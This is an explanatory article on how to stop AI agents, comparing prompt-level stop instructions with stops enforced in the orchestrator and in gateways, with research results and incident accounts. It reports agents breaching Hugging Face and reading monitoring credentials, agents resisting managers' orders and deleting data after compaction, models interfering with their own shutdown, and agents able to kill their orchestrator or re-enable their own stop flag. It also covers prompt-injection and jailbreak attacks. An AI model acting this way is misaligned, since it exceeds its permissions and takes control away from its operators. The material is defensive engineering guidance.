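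OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if an alert pages them and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also building software that would end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every run of a given type at once. On 27 June, the on-call staff could let the run continue if they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

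OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew the warning signs when it ran this test, and the next incident may look different.

### Research models and company accounts

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards. A business that deploys a commercial agent starts from a safer position. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and orchestrator of its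 commercial products. If that result holds up, it counts in favour of the prompt and orchestrator layers, which people tend to dismiss after an incident like Replit's. But most businesses have nobody watching their agents around the clock, so an agent that gets past a barrier could go unnoticed for longer.

The companies also wrote most of the evidence. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates for its investigation and could redact non-public information. METR says it knows of no important redactions beyond those it marks. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response were outside the scope, so the times of the alerts and stops inside OpenAI come from OpenAI's own account. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in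 the attack, for much of the reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled METR.

There is better evidence that the attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and METR found that agents in the transcripts discovered their credentials no longer worked.

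## Experiments comparing instructions with enforced rules

Controlled experiments can measure failure rates, which Lemkin's and Yue's cases could not provide. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested rules written in the model's context, as well as code that checks each tool call before it runs.

### Why a typed rule is a matter of probability

A model's next output depends on its training and the whole context, of which an instruction to stop is only one part. The task favors continuing, later messages can look like permission to continue, and the same context can produce different outputs on different runs. A rule in the prompt therefore holds with some probability at each step, whereas a software check returns the same result for the same call every time.

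Small failure rates add up over a long run. If the shop's refund agent has a 99% chance of following "issue no more refunds" at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it follows the rule for 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. To have a 99% chance of following the rule for all 100 steps, the agent would need a per-step rate of about 99.99%.

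The length of a run depends partly on the agent's other instructions. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents on realistic work tasks with and without instructions to keep going until they had finished, and those instructions raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41. If an agent followed its rules on 99% of calls, the extra calls alone would cut the chance of a run with no violations from about 80% to 66%.

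The instruction to continue may also do harm directly. In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke a rule only in the version that told it to persist. Half of those violations came before the orchestrator had sent any reminder to continue, when the agent had only its initial instructions to complete the task. In a sample of 91 violations from runs with a reminder, the agent had mistaken the reminder for the user's permission in only four. An operator who types "stop" into a system like this is contradicting the orchestrator's earlier instruction not to stop until the task is done.

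### Why real steps are not independent

The 37% figure assumes that steps are independent, but an agent's earlier behaviour is part of the context for its later behaviour. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measured this effect over two turns. In one setting, a DeepSeek model resisted a manager's order in the second turn 25% of the time if it had faced no pressure in the first turn, and 95% of the time if it had resisted a manager's verbal pressure in the first turn. Violations persisted too. After a Kimi model had broken a rule without prompting, it followed the rule again in response to a neutral question 62% of the time, but only 20% of the time if an employee had pressured it with an argument about cost.

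In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the odds that a coding agent followed an instruction fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote, though the decline was uneven. Agents still followed the instruction 55% of the time after first failing to do so.

Clustering can make the 37% figure far too low. If an agent ignores the rule throughout one session in a hundred and follows it perfectly in the other 99, its average compliance per step is still 99%, but 99% of sessions have no violations. Gradual drift has the opposite effect, because a rate measured over the first ten steps overstates compliance at the ninetieth. Many steps also give the agent no chance to break the rule. The calculation fits better where a business starts 100 separate sessions, each with one tempting request. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*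 (2026) measures repeated risk in a similar way, by asking again in fresh sessions.

### Rules that weaken while the model can still read them

A stop instruction tells an agent what not to do, and models may follow such rules less reliably than rules that require something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested models in a software-debugging conversation with eight formatting rules, three requiring something and five forbidding something. At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every response, but 63% of the same responses contained banned bullet points, although nobody had attacked the model or lifted the ban. Gemma 4 31B hardly broke a rule in 363 trials, so the weakness varies by model. The results also may not apply to actions such as deleting a database, because a model may have strong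 formatting habits but no similar habit of deleting data.

Models follow each rule less reliably as more rules are added. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. The share of responses that satisfied every rule had already reached its lowest level at 80 rules. Some decline is inevitable when a response has to satisfy more rules, but compliance with the five rules that were present throughout showed the same pattern. An operator who adds a code freeze to a long file of instructions should expect the model to follow it less reliably than if the freeze were the only instruction.

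How a rule is worded matters as well. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a conversational agent that people used in a trial. The agent ended 98% of sessions with its scripted closing and kept 72% of replies within a two-sentence limit, but it praised or validated users in 52% of its turns despite an instruction not to. An earlier version with a milder instruction had done so in 84% of turns, so firmer wording may have helped, although the two versions also had different users. A "no changes" rule leaves room for judgement even though it looks easy to check, because the agent has to decide whether, for example, restarting a server is a change.

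### What compaction does to standing rules

All of those agents still had the rule in front of them. After compaction, an agent may not.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction, when a summary replaces the earlier conversation. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, worked through a long series of harmless tasks, and then got a request that the rule forbade. A program graded the result by inspecting the agent's final tool call. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke the rule while the full conversation was still in the context. After a single compaction, 30% did, and the rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For five of the models, a judge model checked whether the summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the cases where it was missing and in none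 where it remained.

Chen's further tests suggest that the problem is in the summary, not the agent that reads it. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when working from its own summaries, but 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's. When Chen cut the summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Chen chose deliberately harsh settings, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

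Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as reading out a secret key. A code freeze is company-specific too, because a model's training doesn't include when a freeze is in effect.

Even the perfect score before compaction doesn't show that agents will always follow the rule. In a larger run with five models, Chen found no violations in 270 trials with the rule in view, but that is too few trials to rule out a violation rate as high as 1.4%. An agent with that rate would get through 100 independent requests without a violation only about 24% of the time.

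*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case much like the one Yue suspects. A summary dropped the user's condition and described the task as deleting promotional email. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten messages without approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints on the first paper's test suite, which had 750 cases for each compaction method.

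Those tests mostly used smaller open models, so Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long tasks. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program without copying the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. The models with the largest contexts scored about the same however often the orchestrator compacted the conversation, so their task scores did not reveal the missing rules. The agents could reread their progress from files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

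In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, such as "don't touch the database", around six times more often than descriptions of what to build. This figure counts rules missing from the summaries, not rules that were broken, and the benchmark part of the study used two programs with two runs for each setting.

Developers can avoid much of this loss with little effort. Chen had the orchestrator copy the rule back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and brought violations back to zero. Placing the rule in the system message, the standing instructions that many orchestrators preserve, also prevented any increase, while the same rule in a user's message led to a 50-point rise. A freeze typed into the chat is therefore less reliable than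 one in the agent's configuration. Both remedies guarantee only that the model receives the rule at each call, and it may still not comply.

### KILLBENCH: can text halt an agent that is doing harm?

Lee and colleagues tested something more like a stop button than a rule given in advance. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, measures whether text in a web page or tool output can halt a web-browsing agent in the middle of a harmful task. They call this switch "external", but it is a prompt-layer stop whoever writes it, because the agent reads the text as input.

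The benchmark has 550 malicious prompts, which use ten known techniques for getting around a model's refusals. They ask for eight kinds of harm, including misinformation, harassment, collecting personal data and scanning for security holes, on seven mock websites. The stop text always appears on the second page the agent opens, so every agent that hasn't already refused receives it. The results therefore don't cover cases where the text fails to reach the agent. The halt rate is the share of agents receiving the text that stopped immediately, before doing any harm. Without the stop text, GPT-5.2 completed 38% of the malicious tasks, Qwen3.6 61%, Grok-4.3 93% and Gemma 4 more than 99%.

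Lee and colleagues wrote or generated four texts, and also planted each in 250 harmless tasks to see whether it would stop legitimate agents.

| Text in the page | Mean halt rate, malicious tasks | Harmless tasks GPT-5.2 completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, wording found by automated search across several models | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A forged system message ordering the agent to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
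| A legal notice banning automated access | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised to trigger refusals | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The averages hide very large differences between models and between ways of setting up the agent. These are the halt rates for AutoGuard:

| Model | Ordinary agent | Agent instructed to ignore stop text | Agent that also sees images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.8% | 18.5% | 91.3% |
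| Grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 32.3% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 47.8% | 13.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 22.4% | 1.3% | 25.7% |

One added instruction cut GPT-5.2's halt rate from 83% to under 19%, and an attacker who controls a hijacked agent's instructions can add a line like that. Removing a model's safety training had a less uniform effect. An "uncensored" Qwen model still halted 39% of the time for AutoGuard but in fewer than 1% of runs for the legal notice. Topic and attack technique mattered much less, with average halt rates between about 26% and 35% across all eight kinds of harm.

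Lee and colleagues treat the damage to harmless agents as the main unsolved problem. It is a problem for a website owner, but it matters much less to an operator who sends "stop" to a single agent, since she wants that agent to halt whatever it is doing. She might also succeed more often, because she writes as the agent's user rather than through a web page, and her agent usually has an ordinary task and no prompt designed to override refusals. In KILLBENCH, however, the text is guaranteed to arrive, which was not true when Yue sent hers by phone.

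Lee and colleagues also ran each combination of text, model and set-up only once, so there are no error bars. They ran the harmless tasks on only one model, and they measured whether agents halted without checking whether the harm would have succeeded. I'd trust the size of the gap between 98% and 1%, but not the ranking of two texts one percentage point apart.

A separate group of experiments concerns models that interfere with their own shutdown, and in contrived settings some models have done so.

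### Experiments that check each call in code

With enforced rules, the model can produce any call, but a program decides whether the call runs. Two systems from early 2025 showed that this can work, though their numbers come from models that developers have since replaced.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules, which runs inside the orchestrator. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the software asks the user. The software can also end the run, carry out a fixed action, or have the model re-examine its plan, which hands the decision back to the model.

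In a simulated household, a robot agent without enforced rules carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the worst category, which was breaking and dropping things. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but it completed slightly fewer safe tasks (54.3%, down from 58.6%). For a code-writing agent, the rules caught more than 90% of risky runs. Evaluating a rule took under 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted about 25 seconds on average.

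The zeros are less impressive because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code. One generated rule banned pouring any liquid, which would prevent spills on a laptop but also stop the agent from watering a houseplant.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for tasks that nobody has foreseen. The model reads the user's request and drafts a list of permitted calls, down to their arguments, such as sending a Slack message only to Alice. Ordinary code then blocks any call that isn't on the list. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose a new list. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new list allows anything the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval, which was the case for only 6%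 of changes.

The main test planted malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. The checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, with little change in the agent's ability to do its real work. These tests automatically approved every change that widened the list, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the changes, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo.

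The ASB test also comes closest to directly comparing text instructions with rules enforced in code. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with three defences that only add text, such as telling the agent to disregard any command except the user's, and those did little to reduce attacks. The agent in the main tests ran on gpt-4o, a weak model by current standards. Without any defence, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. Better models leave fewer attacks for the code to stop, but Progent still stopped most of them.

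*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a system tried on OpenClaw that combines instructions with enforced rules. One part writes a short list of permitted tools into the agent's instructions, on the theory that an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't know about. It also writes the forbidden tools into OpenClaw's configuration, so that the software refuses them. A separate proxy inspects the tool calls in each model response and removes dangerous ones before OpenClaw can run them.

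Sidik and Rokach credit the first part, which cut the average number of tools offered from 13 to 4.5, with about 80% of the improvement in their main score. That score is the number of tools used divided by the number offered. Because the agent made about one call per task either way, offering fewer tools automatically raised the score, so the improvement is weak evidence of safety. Sidik and Rokach report that the proxy added nothing to the score but was the only part that kept dangerous calls from running.

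In a test on 500 automatically generated tasks, the proxy intercepted 447 calls and blocked 26% of them, including all 70 attempts to run shell commands. Of 100 adversarial tasks, the agent's model refused 54 by itself, the proxy blocked 38, and the other eight produced no dangerous call. About 22 of the blocked calls, nearly a fifth, were harmless attempts to write files. Those mistakes came from a small language model that served as a second check. That check took about 800 milliseconds, while the fixed rules took 0.1.

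On AgentDojo, AgentWarden barely helped, with successful attacks falling only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that the benchmark hides its attacks in tool outputs and their system governs tool calls. That can't be the whole explanation, since Progent also governs only tool calls. The likelier difference is in the rules. AgentWarden looks for dangerous tools and patterns, but an attack that sends an ordinary payment to the wrong person uses a tool that the task needs. Progent checks who the payment goes to. (The two tests used different models and settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

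This weakness matters less for a rule that blocks every call from an agent than for a selective rule. Most of Progent's and AgentSpec's errors come from having to tell good calls from bad ones, which a full block doesn't require.

The proxy's check can fully stop an agent only if every call goes through it. Sidik and Rokach found that one agent framework could run shell commands on the host machine without producing any tool call that the proxy could inspect. In another test, a model answered a request for a remote-access backdoor by writing out the command as plain text. The proxy let the reply through because it wasn't a tool call, and a user could then have pasted the command into a terminal.

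### What typed stops do well

Prompt instructions are still useful. They take only a few dozen tokens and no new software, and in Chen's tests they worked every time while they stayed in context. They can also express conditions that a program would struggle to check. For example, a gateway can't easily enforce "don't promise customers anything the policy doesn't cover", but a model can follow that instruction much of the time.

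A written instruction also lets an agent finish tidily. The shop's operator can write "finish the refund you're on, list the customers you haven't answered, then stop". If she kills the process instead, somebody has to work out from Stripe's records whether the last refund went through. Text can also guide an agent after software blocks an action. Progent returns an error that explains the refusal, so the agent can adjust and carry on with the permitted part of its work. This helps when a rule is meant to block only some actions, but not when the operator wants the agent to stop.

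### What the tests leave out

The researchers ran these agents on mock websites, simulated tools and generated tasks, without real customers or money. Only AgentWarden ran on a working OpenClaw installation, and its tasks there were mostly artificial. Live systems have credentials left in files, colleagues who restart things, and requests that nobody thought to test.

Another limitation of KILLBENCH is that its strongest models, Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.2, now have successors. Newer models may follow text instructions better, which would raise the scores for those instructions. They may also be better at finding ways around a check, but a benchmark in which the agent makes only one call can't measure that.

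None of these tests reproduced the situation Yue encountered by accident, in which an operator types "stop" to an agent halfway through legitimate work while the message sits in a real queue and the context fills up. None compared how long the same agent took to stop when given the same command as text and as code. KILLBENCH tests whether agents comply with a stop command but not whether the command reaches them. The compaction studies test delivery, but only of rules that users wrote long before they were needed.

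## Stops in the orchestrator: flags, aborts and cancelled runs

The orchestrator can stop an agent without the model's cooperation, because a tool call is only text until the orchestrator runs it. Developers mostly build this stop as a flag or an abort. A stop flag is a stored value, such as "refund agent: off", that the loop reads before it continues. An abort is a signal to end one particular run. Both work only where developers have written code to check for them, and an agent may already have started work in places without that code.

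### Where the loop has to check

To stop promptly, the refund agent's loop has to read the flag before each model call and again before each tool call:

```
repeat
    if the stop flag is on, end the run
    send the context to the model
    if the reply has no tool calls, end the run
    for each tool call in the reply
        if the stop flag is on, end the run
        run the call and add its result to the context
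```

Checking the flag before each model call saves the cost of another reply, but checking it before each tool call does more to prevent harm. The model may take many seconds to reply, and the operator may turn the flag on during that time. If the agent requests ten refunds in one reply and the loop checks only before model calls, all ten go out even if the operator turns the flag on after the first.

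If the orchestrator checks the flag only at the start of a run, the switch blocks new runs but does not stop runs already in progress. Suppose an agent is issuing 200 refunds, one every 4 seconds, which takes over 13 minutes. If the operator turns the flag on after one minute, 15 refunds have already gone out and the other 185 will follow.

Even with both checks, the loop can't end a call that is already running. The orchestrator has to pass a cancellation signal into the tool, and the tool has to respond to it. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) describes a fix for a bug in which OpenClaw's stop command did nothing during a long user-requested compaction, because the compaction code had no abort signal. The checks also miss any tool that the orchestrator doesn't run itself. *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, an article from Unleash, which sells feature-flag software, reports that OpenAI's tool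 checks for developers skip some hosted tools and handoffs between agents.

A stop button also needs code behind it. When a user clicks stop on an agent in Slack, Slack ends any reply streaming into the chat and sends an event to the agent's app. According to Slack's *agent session stopped*, the app must then stop its own work. If its developers never wrote code to do that, the reply stops but the app keeps working, for example by issuing refunds.

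### How a flag reaches a running agent

Software teams use feature flags to turn functions on and off without releasing a new version. Unleash proposes wrapping each of an agent's tools in a flag, so an operator could switch off create_refund for every agent or restrict it to a group of users.

The flag is usually stored in a separate service, and the orchestrator's loop reads a copy in its own memory. The orchestrator can update that copy by polling the service, or the service can stream each change over an open connection. A streamed change normally arrives in well under a second, but if the connection drops unnoticed, the orchestrator keeps the old value.

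Unleash recommends keeping a local copy of the flag because a network request at every step would slow down an agent that takes thousands of steps a minute. It also promises an "instant" kill switch. Reading the copy is nearly instant, but the value may be out of date, and Unleash doesn't specify in its article how often the copy refreshes.

Suppose the shop runs the refund agent on three parallel workers. Each worker sends one refund every 4 seconds and caches the flag for 15 seconds. In the worst case, the operator turns the flag on just after all three workers have refreshed their caches. Each worker can then start refunds at about 0, 4, 8 and 12 seconds before it reads the flag again. That makes 12 refunds, or $480 if each is for $40. If the operator's timing is random, the average delay is 7.5 seconds and the workers start about six refunds.

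| How each worker reads the flag | Longest delay | Most refunds started after the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once, at the start of the run | The rest of the run | All that remain |
| From a copy refreshed every 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 12 |
| From a copy refreshed every 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 6 |
| From the service, before every call | The moment between check and call | None, apart from calls that had just passed the check |

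In every row, up to three refunds, one per worker, may also be in flight when the operator turns the flag on, and a fresh check can't recall them. A worker may also read the flag while it is off, then send a refund just after the operator turns it on. Each worker can send only one refund in that gap, so with fresh checks the total stays at three at most.

The fresh check adds little delay here, about 1% of a 4-second step if a request to the flag service takes 50 milliseconds. Unleash's concern about latency applies to programs that make many tool calls for each model reply, and even those could use the cached value when reading data and check the flag again before making payments.

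### When the flag service is down

An orchestrator that can't reach the flag service commonly keeps using the last value it received. If that value allowed the agent to run, the flag fails open for as long as the outage lasts.

A restart during the outage can be worse. The new process has no last value, so it uses a hardcoded default. If that default is "not stopped", the restart cancels the operator's earlier stop. A flag named "agent allowed" that defaults to false is safer than one named "agent stopped" that defaults to false, although the two behave the same while the service is up.

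Developers can go further by making the loop require recent permission to run, such as a value the service has confirmed within the last 30 seconds. If confirmations stop for any reason, the run stops too. This fails closed, but the shop could limit the disruption by blocking only refunds when there is no fresh confirmation, while the agent keeps reading messages and drafting replies.

The agents that cause an emergency can also knock out the flag service an operator needs to stop them. In July 2026 the activity of OpenAI's agents knocked out one of the company's internal services, and a flag service on the same network could fail in the same way.

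### One chat message, two treatments

In OpenClaw, the effect of a stop request depends on which path the message takes. If an authorised user sends the word "stop" as a whole message, OpenClaw aborts the run. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, messages that consist only of a command skip both the queue and the model. A request such as "please leave my inbox alone" goes to the model as ordinary text.

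By default OpenClaw "steers" such text into the current run. Suppose the agent has asked for five tool calls, to run one after another, and the text arrives during the first. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes the sequence:

1. The first call finishes, because steering doesn't interrupt a running tool.
2. The software sees the waiting message and skips the other four calls.
3. It records each skipped call as not run, so that the model knows.
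4. It adds the user's message to the context and calls the model.
5. The model decides what to do, and it may request the same four calls again.

If the five calls run in parallel, the software launches them together and none can be skipped. In an earlier version of the OpenClaw guide, the loop finished the whole batch in every case, so the sequential version now pauses sooner. The pause is an improvement for text, but what happens after it depends on the model.

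Users can change this behaviour by choosing a different mode. In "followup" and "collect" modes, ordinary messages wait until the run ends, so a message asking the agent to stop would reach the model only after the agent had finished. In "interrupt" mode, any new message aborts the current run and starts a new one on that message. OpenClaw warns that a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", while a stop command reports what it cancelled.

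Coding agents also treat typed messages this way. In Replit today, a message sent while the agent is working either joins the current turn or waits for the next, according to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent treats anything a user types while it is thinking as guidance for the current task. GitHub suggests this as a way to "interrupt an agent that is heading in the wrong direction", but the model receives the message as text to consider.

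### When OpenClaw added Yue's phrases

While the agent was deleting her email, Summer Yue sent messages including "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three as phrases that trigger an abort, but the code history shows that they were not on the list when she sent them.

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the change that expanded the list, shows that the software previously recognised six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. It compared each with the entire message, so "Stop don't do anything" didn't match and went to the model as text. If Yue's copy had that list, sending the single word "stop" from her phone would have triggered the abort.

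The change added the stop phrases "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". Its tests still required the software to treat "do not do that" as ordinary text, and a later edit added that phrase. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) name "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" but don't spell out "stop don't do anything". Willison reproduced Yue's posts on 23 February, and the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) had reported the release by 25 February.

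The phrases therefore reached users after the incident, within about two days of its becoming widely known. Her case probably prompted the change, since the release notes use "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as their example of an emergency message. However, neither the code change nor the release notes mention her.

The longer list still has gaps. The code in that change ignores capital letters, extra spaces and punctuation at the end of a message, but not punctuation in the middle, so "Stop, don't do anything", with a comma, would still have gone to the model. The current documentation also no longer lists "wait", which used to trigger an abort. Strict matching makes sense because someone who writes "stop by the shop's website and check the price" doesn't want to end the run. But a user in a panic won't consult a list, so a dedicated command or button is safer than relying on phrases.

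Whether a stop command works also depends on who sends it. OpenClaw silently ignores command-only messages from unauthorised senders, so a colleague in a group chat who sees the agent misbehaving and types "/stop" may get no reply and fail to stop the agent.

### What an abort leaves running

An agent can start work that continues after its own loop ends. For example, it can launch sub-agents, which are separate agents that handle parts of the task. In OpenClaw, each session can have up to five active sub-agents by default, and these can launch their own, down to a depth of five.

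Different stops reach different parts of this tree. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" ends the session's work, clears its queue and cancels the whole tree of sub-agents. A program that calls the abort function without naming a run ends the parent's work but not the sub-agents. The sub-agents also keep running if the parent finishes or times out, so a time limit on the parent does not stop them. The "/stop" command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, which is more useful than reporting only "stopped".

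Even OpenClaw's full "/stop" leaves a command running if the agent deliberately started it in the background. If the refund agent writes a script to issue 200 refunds and starts it that way, the script keeps paying customers after the operator stops the agent. OpenClaw tells users to end such a process by asking the agent to run a kill command, which puts the stop back in the prompt layer. OpenClaw also has a "!stop" command for background jobs, but it belongs to a set of shell commands that is off by default.

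Scheduled jobs need their own stop too. OpenClaw can start agents on a schedule, in separate sessions, but its description of "/stop" covers only the current run, that session's queue and its sub-agents. An operator who stops a nightly refund job should expect it to start again the next night unless she also deletes the schedule.

Without a cutoff, a message queued before a stop can also start a new run after it. OpenClaw (2026) fixed this in version 2026.2.26 by skipping old messages in the queue when a user sends "/stop".

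Recovery features cause the opposite problem to leftovers, because they bring back work that had ended. After a restart, OpenClaw resumes unfinished sub-agents, including those whose process someone killed, once it has confirmed that the person who started them still has access. It doesn't resume work that a user explicitly stopped. Someone who kills the program at the computer, as Yue did, may therefore see sub-agents return when it restarts, while "/stop" would have ended them permanently.

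Cloudflare, which hosts agents on its network, provides an abort function that stops a sub-agent and everything below it at once. However, Cloudflare's *sub agents* notes that the sub-agent keeps its stored data and starts again the next time anything calls it. If the parent is still running, that call could come seconds later.

### Pausing for approval, and surviving a restart

An orchestrator can also hold an action until a person approves it, so no one has to notice a problem and press a switch. But if the orchestrator keeps its record of the pause only in memory, a crash or restart can erase that record, and the agent may drop the action or propose it again.

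*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a system that stores a pause as a task state. A company uses it for tasks such as updating staff schedules across chains of stores. One model proposes actions, and a separate model call reviews the riskier ones. Before carrying out an action, a component named ToolGateway checks, among other things, the user's permissions and whether the same action has already run. If ToolGateway rates the action as medium or high risk, the task enters the "pending_approval" state.

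The system saves this state in a checkpoint, a stored record of the task's progress. After a restart, it rebuilds the task from the checkpoint alone, so the task is still waiting, whereas ordinary crash recovery tends to set an agent going again. If the shop required approval for refunds above $100, a $300 refund that was waiting when the server crashed overnight would still be waiting in the morning.

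Pan and Hou tested AgentRunner on 537 real tasks. A single agent lacking these controls carried out high-risk operations without review at a rate of 12.8%, compared with 0.5% for the full system. Removing only the reviewing model raised the rate to 6.3%, so much of the protection came from that model's judgement. Pan and Hou didn't measure the effect of the saved pause separately.

A model also helps set how much scrutiny each task gets. It picks the wrong level at first for about 3.4% of tasks, though the system can raise the level later. When the reviewing model rates its confidence in an objection as low, the system turns the block into a warning. Pan and Hou say it is "architecturally impossible" for an agent to bypass the ToolGateway, but they leave a formal proof of its safety to future work.

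Whoever stops the agent also has to deal with any saved pauses. If the shop shuts down the refund agent but leaves six refunds waiting for approval, an employee who later clears the list could send all six. The shutdown procedure has to reject the pending refunds or at least mark them as suspect.

### When the agent can reach its own switch

None of these mechanisms depends on the model's cooperation. But an orchestrator is an ordinary program with a process, a configuration file and often a stored flag, and many agents can write and run commands. If those commands run on the same machine and under the same user account as the orchestrator, the operating system will normally let them end its process or edit its files.

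OpenClaw can be set up this way. Its execution settings include running commands on the machine that hosts the Gateway, the central process that starts agent runs. By default, it also allows tool actions that restart the Gateway, according to OpenClaw. The release notes for 2026.2.24 list a fix that keeps the configuration file compatible with "agent edits", which suggests that agents already change the file in normal use. For setups that several people share, OpenClaw recommends in the same notes running every session in a sandbox and giving agents fewer tools.

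An agent can remove its stop flag by accident. Suppose a developer implements the flag as a file named STOP in the project folder. A coding agent tidying up the project could run "git clean -fd", a common command that deletes files Git doesn't track. The next check would find no flag, and the agent would keep running.

Remote flags have a version of this problem. Unleash offers a tool server that lets coding assistants create flags and change how widely they apply. This is convenient for releasing software, but an assistant whose access includes its own stop flag can turn itself back on.

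How often agents do this in ordinary work is unknown. The nearest real case is OpenAI's in July 2026, when agents read stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. Those agents were research models with a hacking task, so the case shows that an agent can reach the controls around it, but it is little evidence of how a refund agent usually behaves.

The defence is to put the switch where the agent's commands can't reach it. The agent's code can run in a sandbox under a different account, while the flag sits on another machine and the orchestrator has read-only access to it. A developer can test this by opening a shell with the agent's own permissions and trying to change the flag, kill the orchestrator and start a process that survives an abort. If any of these attempts succeeds, the orchestrator's stop depends on the agent never doing the same.

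## Stops at the tool gateway or proxy

A tool gateway can run on a separate machine, under an account that the agent's commands can't reach, so an agent that can edit files or kill processes around its orchestrator can't easily lift a block set there. The gateway also receives each call with its details filled in, such as the payment number and amount of a refund, so an operator can refuse refunds without stopping the agent's other work. But the gateway controls only the calls that reach it, and the agent may have another way to call the same tool.

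### How a gateway handles one call

Suppose the model asks to refund the $40 kettle. The orchestrator sends the call to the gateway, which then does the following:

1. It identifies the agent. The orchestrator attaches a token, a short signed text that names the caller. The gateway checks the signature and reads the agent's identifier.
2. It looks up the policy. Parwani (2026), in *From Guardrails to Governance*, lists the questions to ask here: whether this agent may use this system, whether it may perform this operation, whether the values are within bounds, and whether current conditions permit the call. A kill switch is one of those conditions.
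3. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person decides.
4. If it allows the call, it attaches the real Stripe key and forwards the request.
5. It logs the decision and returns Stripe's answer, or a refusal, to the orchestrator.

If the refund agent and the shop's marketing agent use the same token, the gateway can't stop one without the other. MuleSoft, which sells software that connects business systems, describes a set-up in *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* where administrators have to register each agent under its own name and ID. Its gateway also accepts a typed list of agents to block, but it compares IDs character for character, so a misspelled ID won't block the intended agent.

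### Tool calls and model calls

A model gateway sits between the orchestrator and the language model, and blocking there has a different effect from blocking at a tool gateway. Vendors sell both under names such as "AI gateway", and one product can do both jobs. MuleSoft's Omni Gateway, for example, sits in the path of traffic to models, to tools and between agents.

Suppose the model has asked for ten refunds in one reply, and the orchestrator has sent the first when the operator presses the switch.

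| | Block at the tool gateway | Block at the model gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other nine refunds | Refused, so $360 stays with the shop | Paid, because the orchestrator already has the calls |
| The next model call | Succeeds, and the model reads nine refusals | Fails, so the model can propose nothing new |
| The agent afterwards | Can answer customers and try other tools | Stalls, unless the orchestrator can reach another model |

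To stop the agent completely, an operator needs to block both its tool calls and its model calls. Blocking only model calls is better suited to runaway spending on the model, but it also prevents the agent from listing the customers it hasn't answered.

### Blocking refunds and allowing order look-ups

A gateway can apply a block to anything that it can recognise in a request.

| Target | What the gateway refuses | What still works |
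| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | Every call with the refund agent's identity | The shop's other agents |
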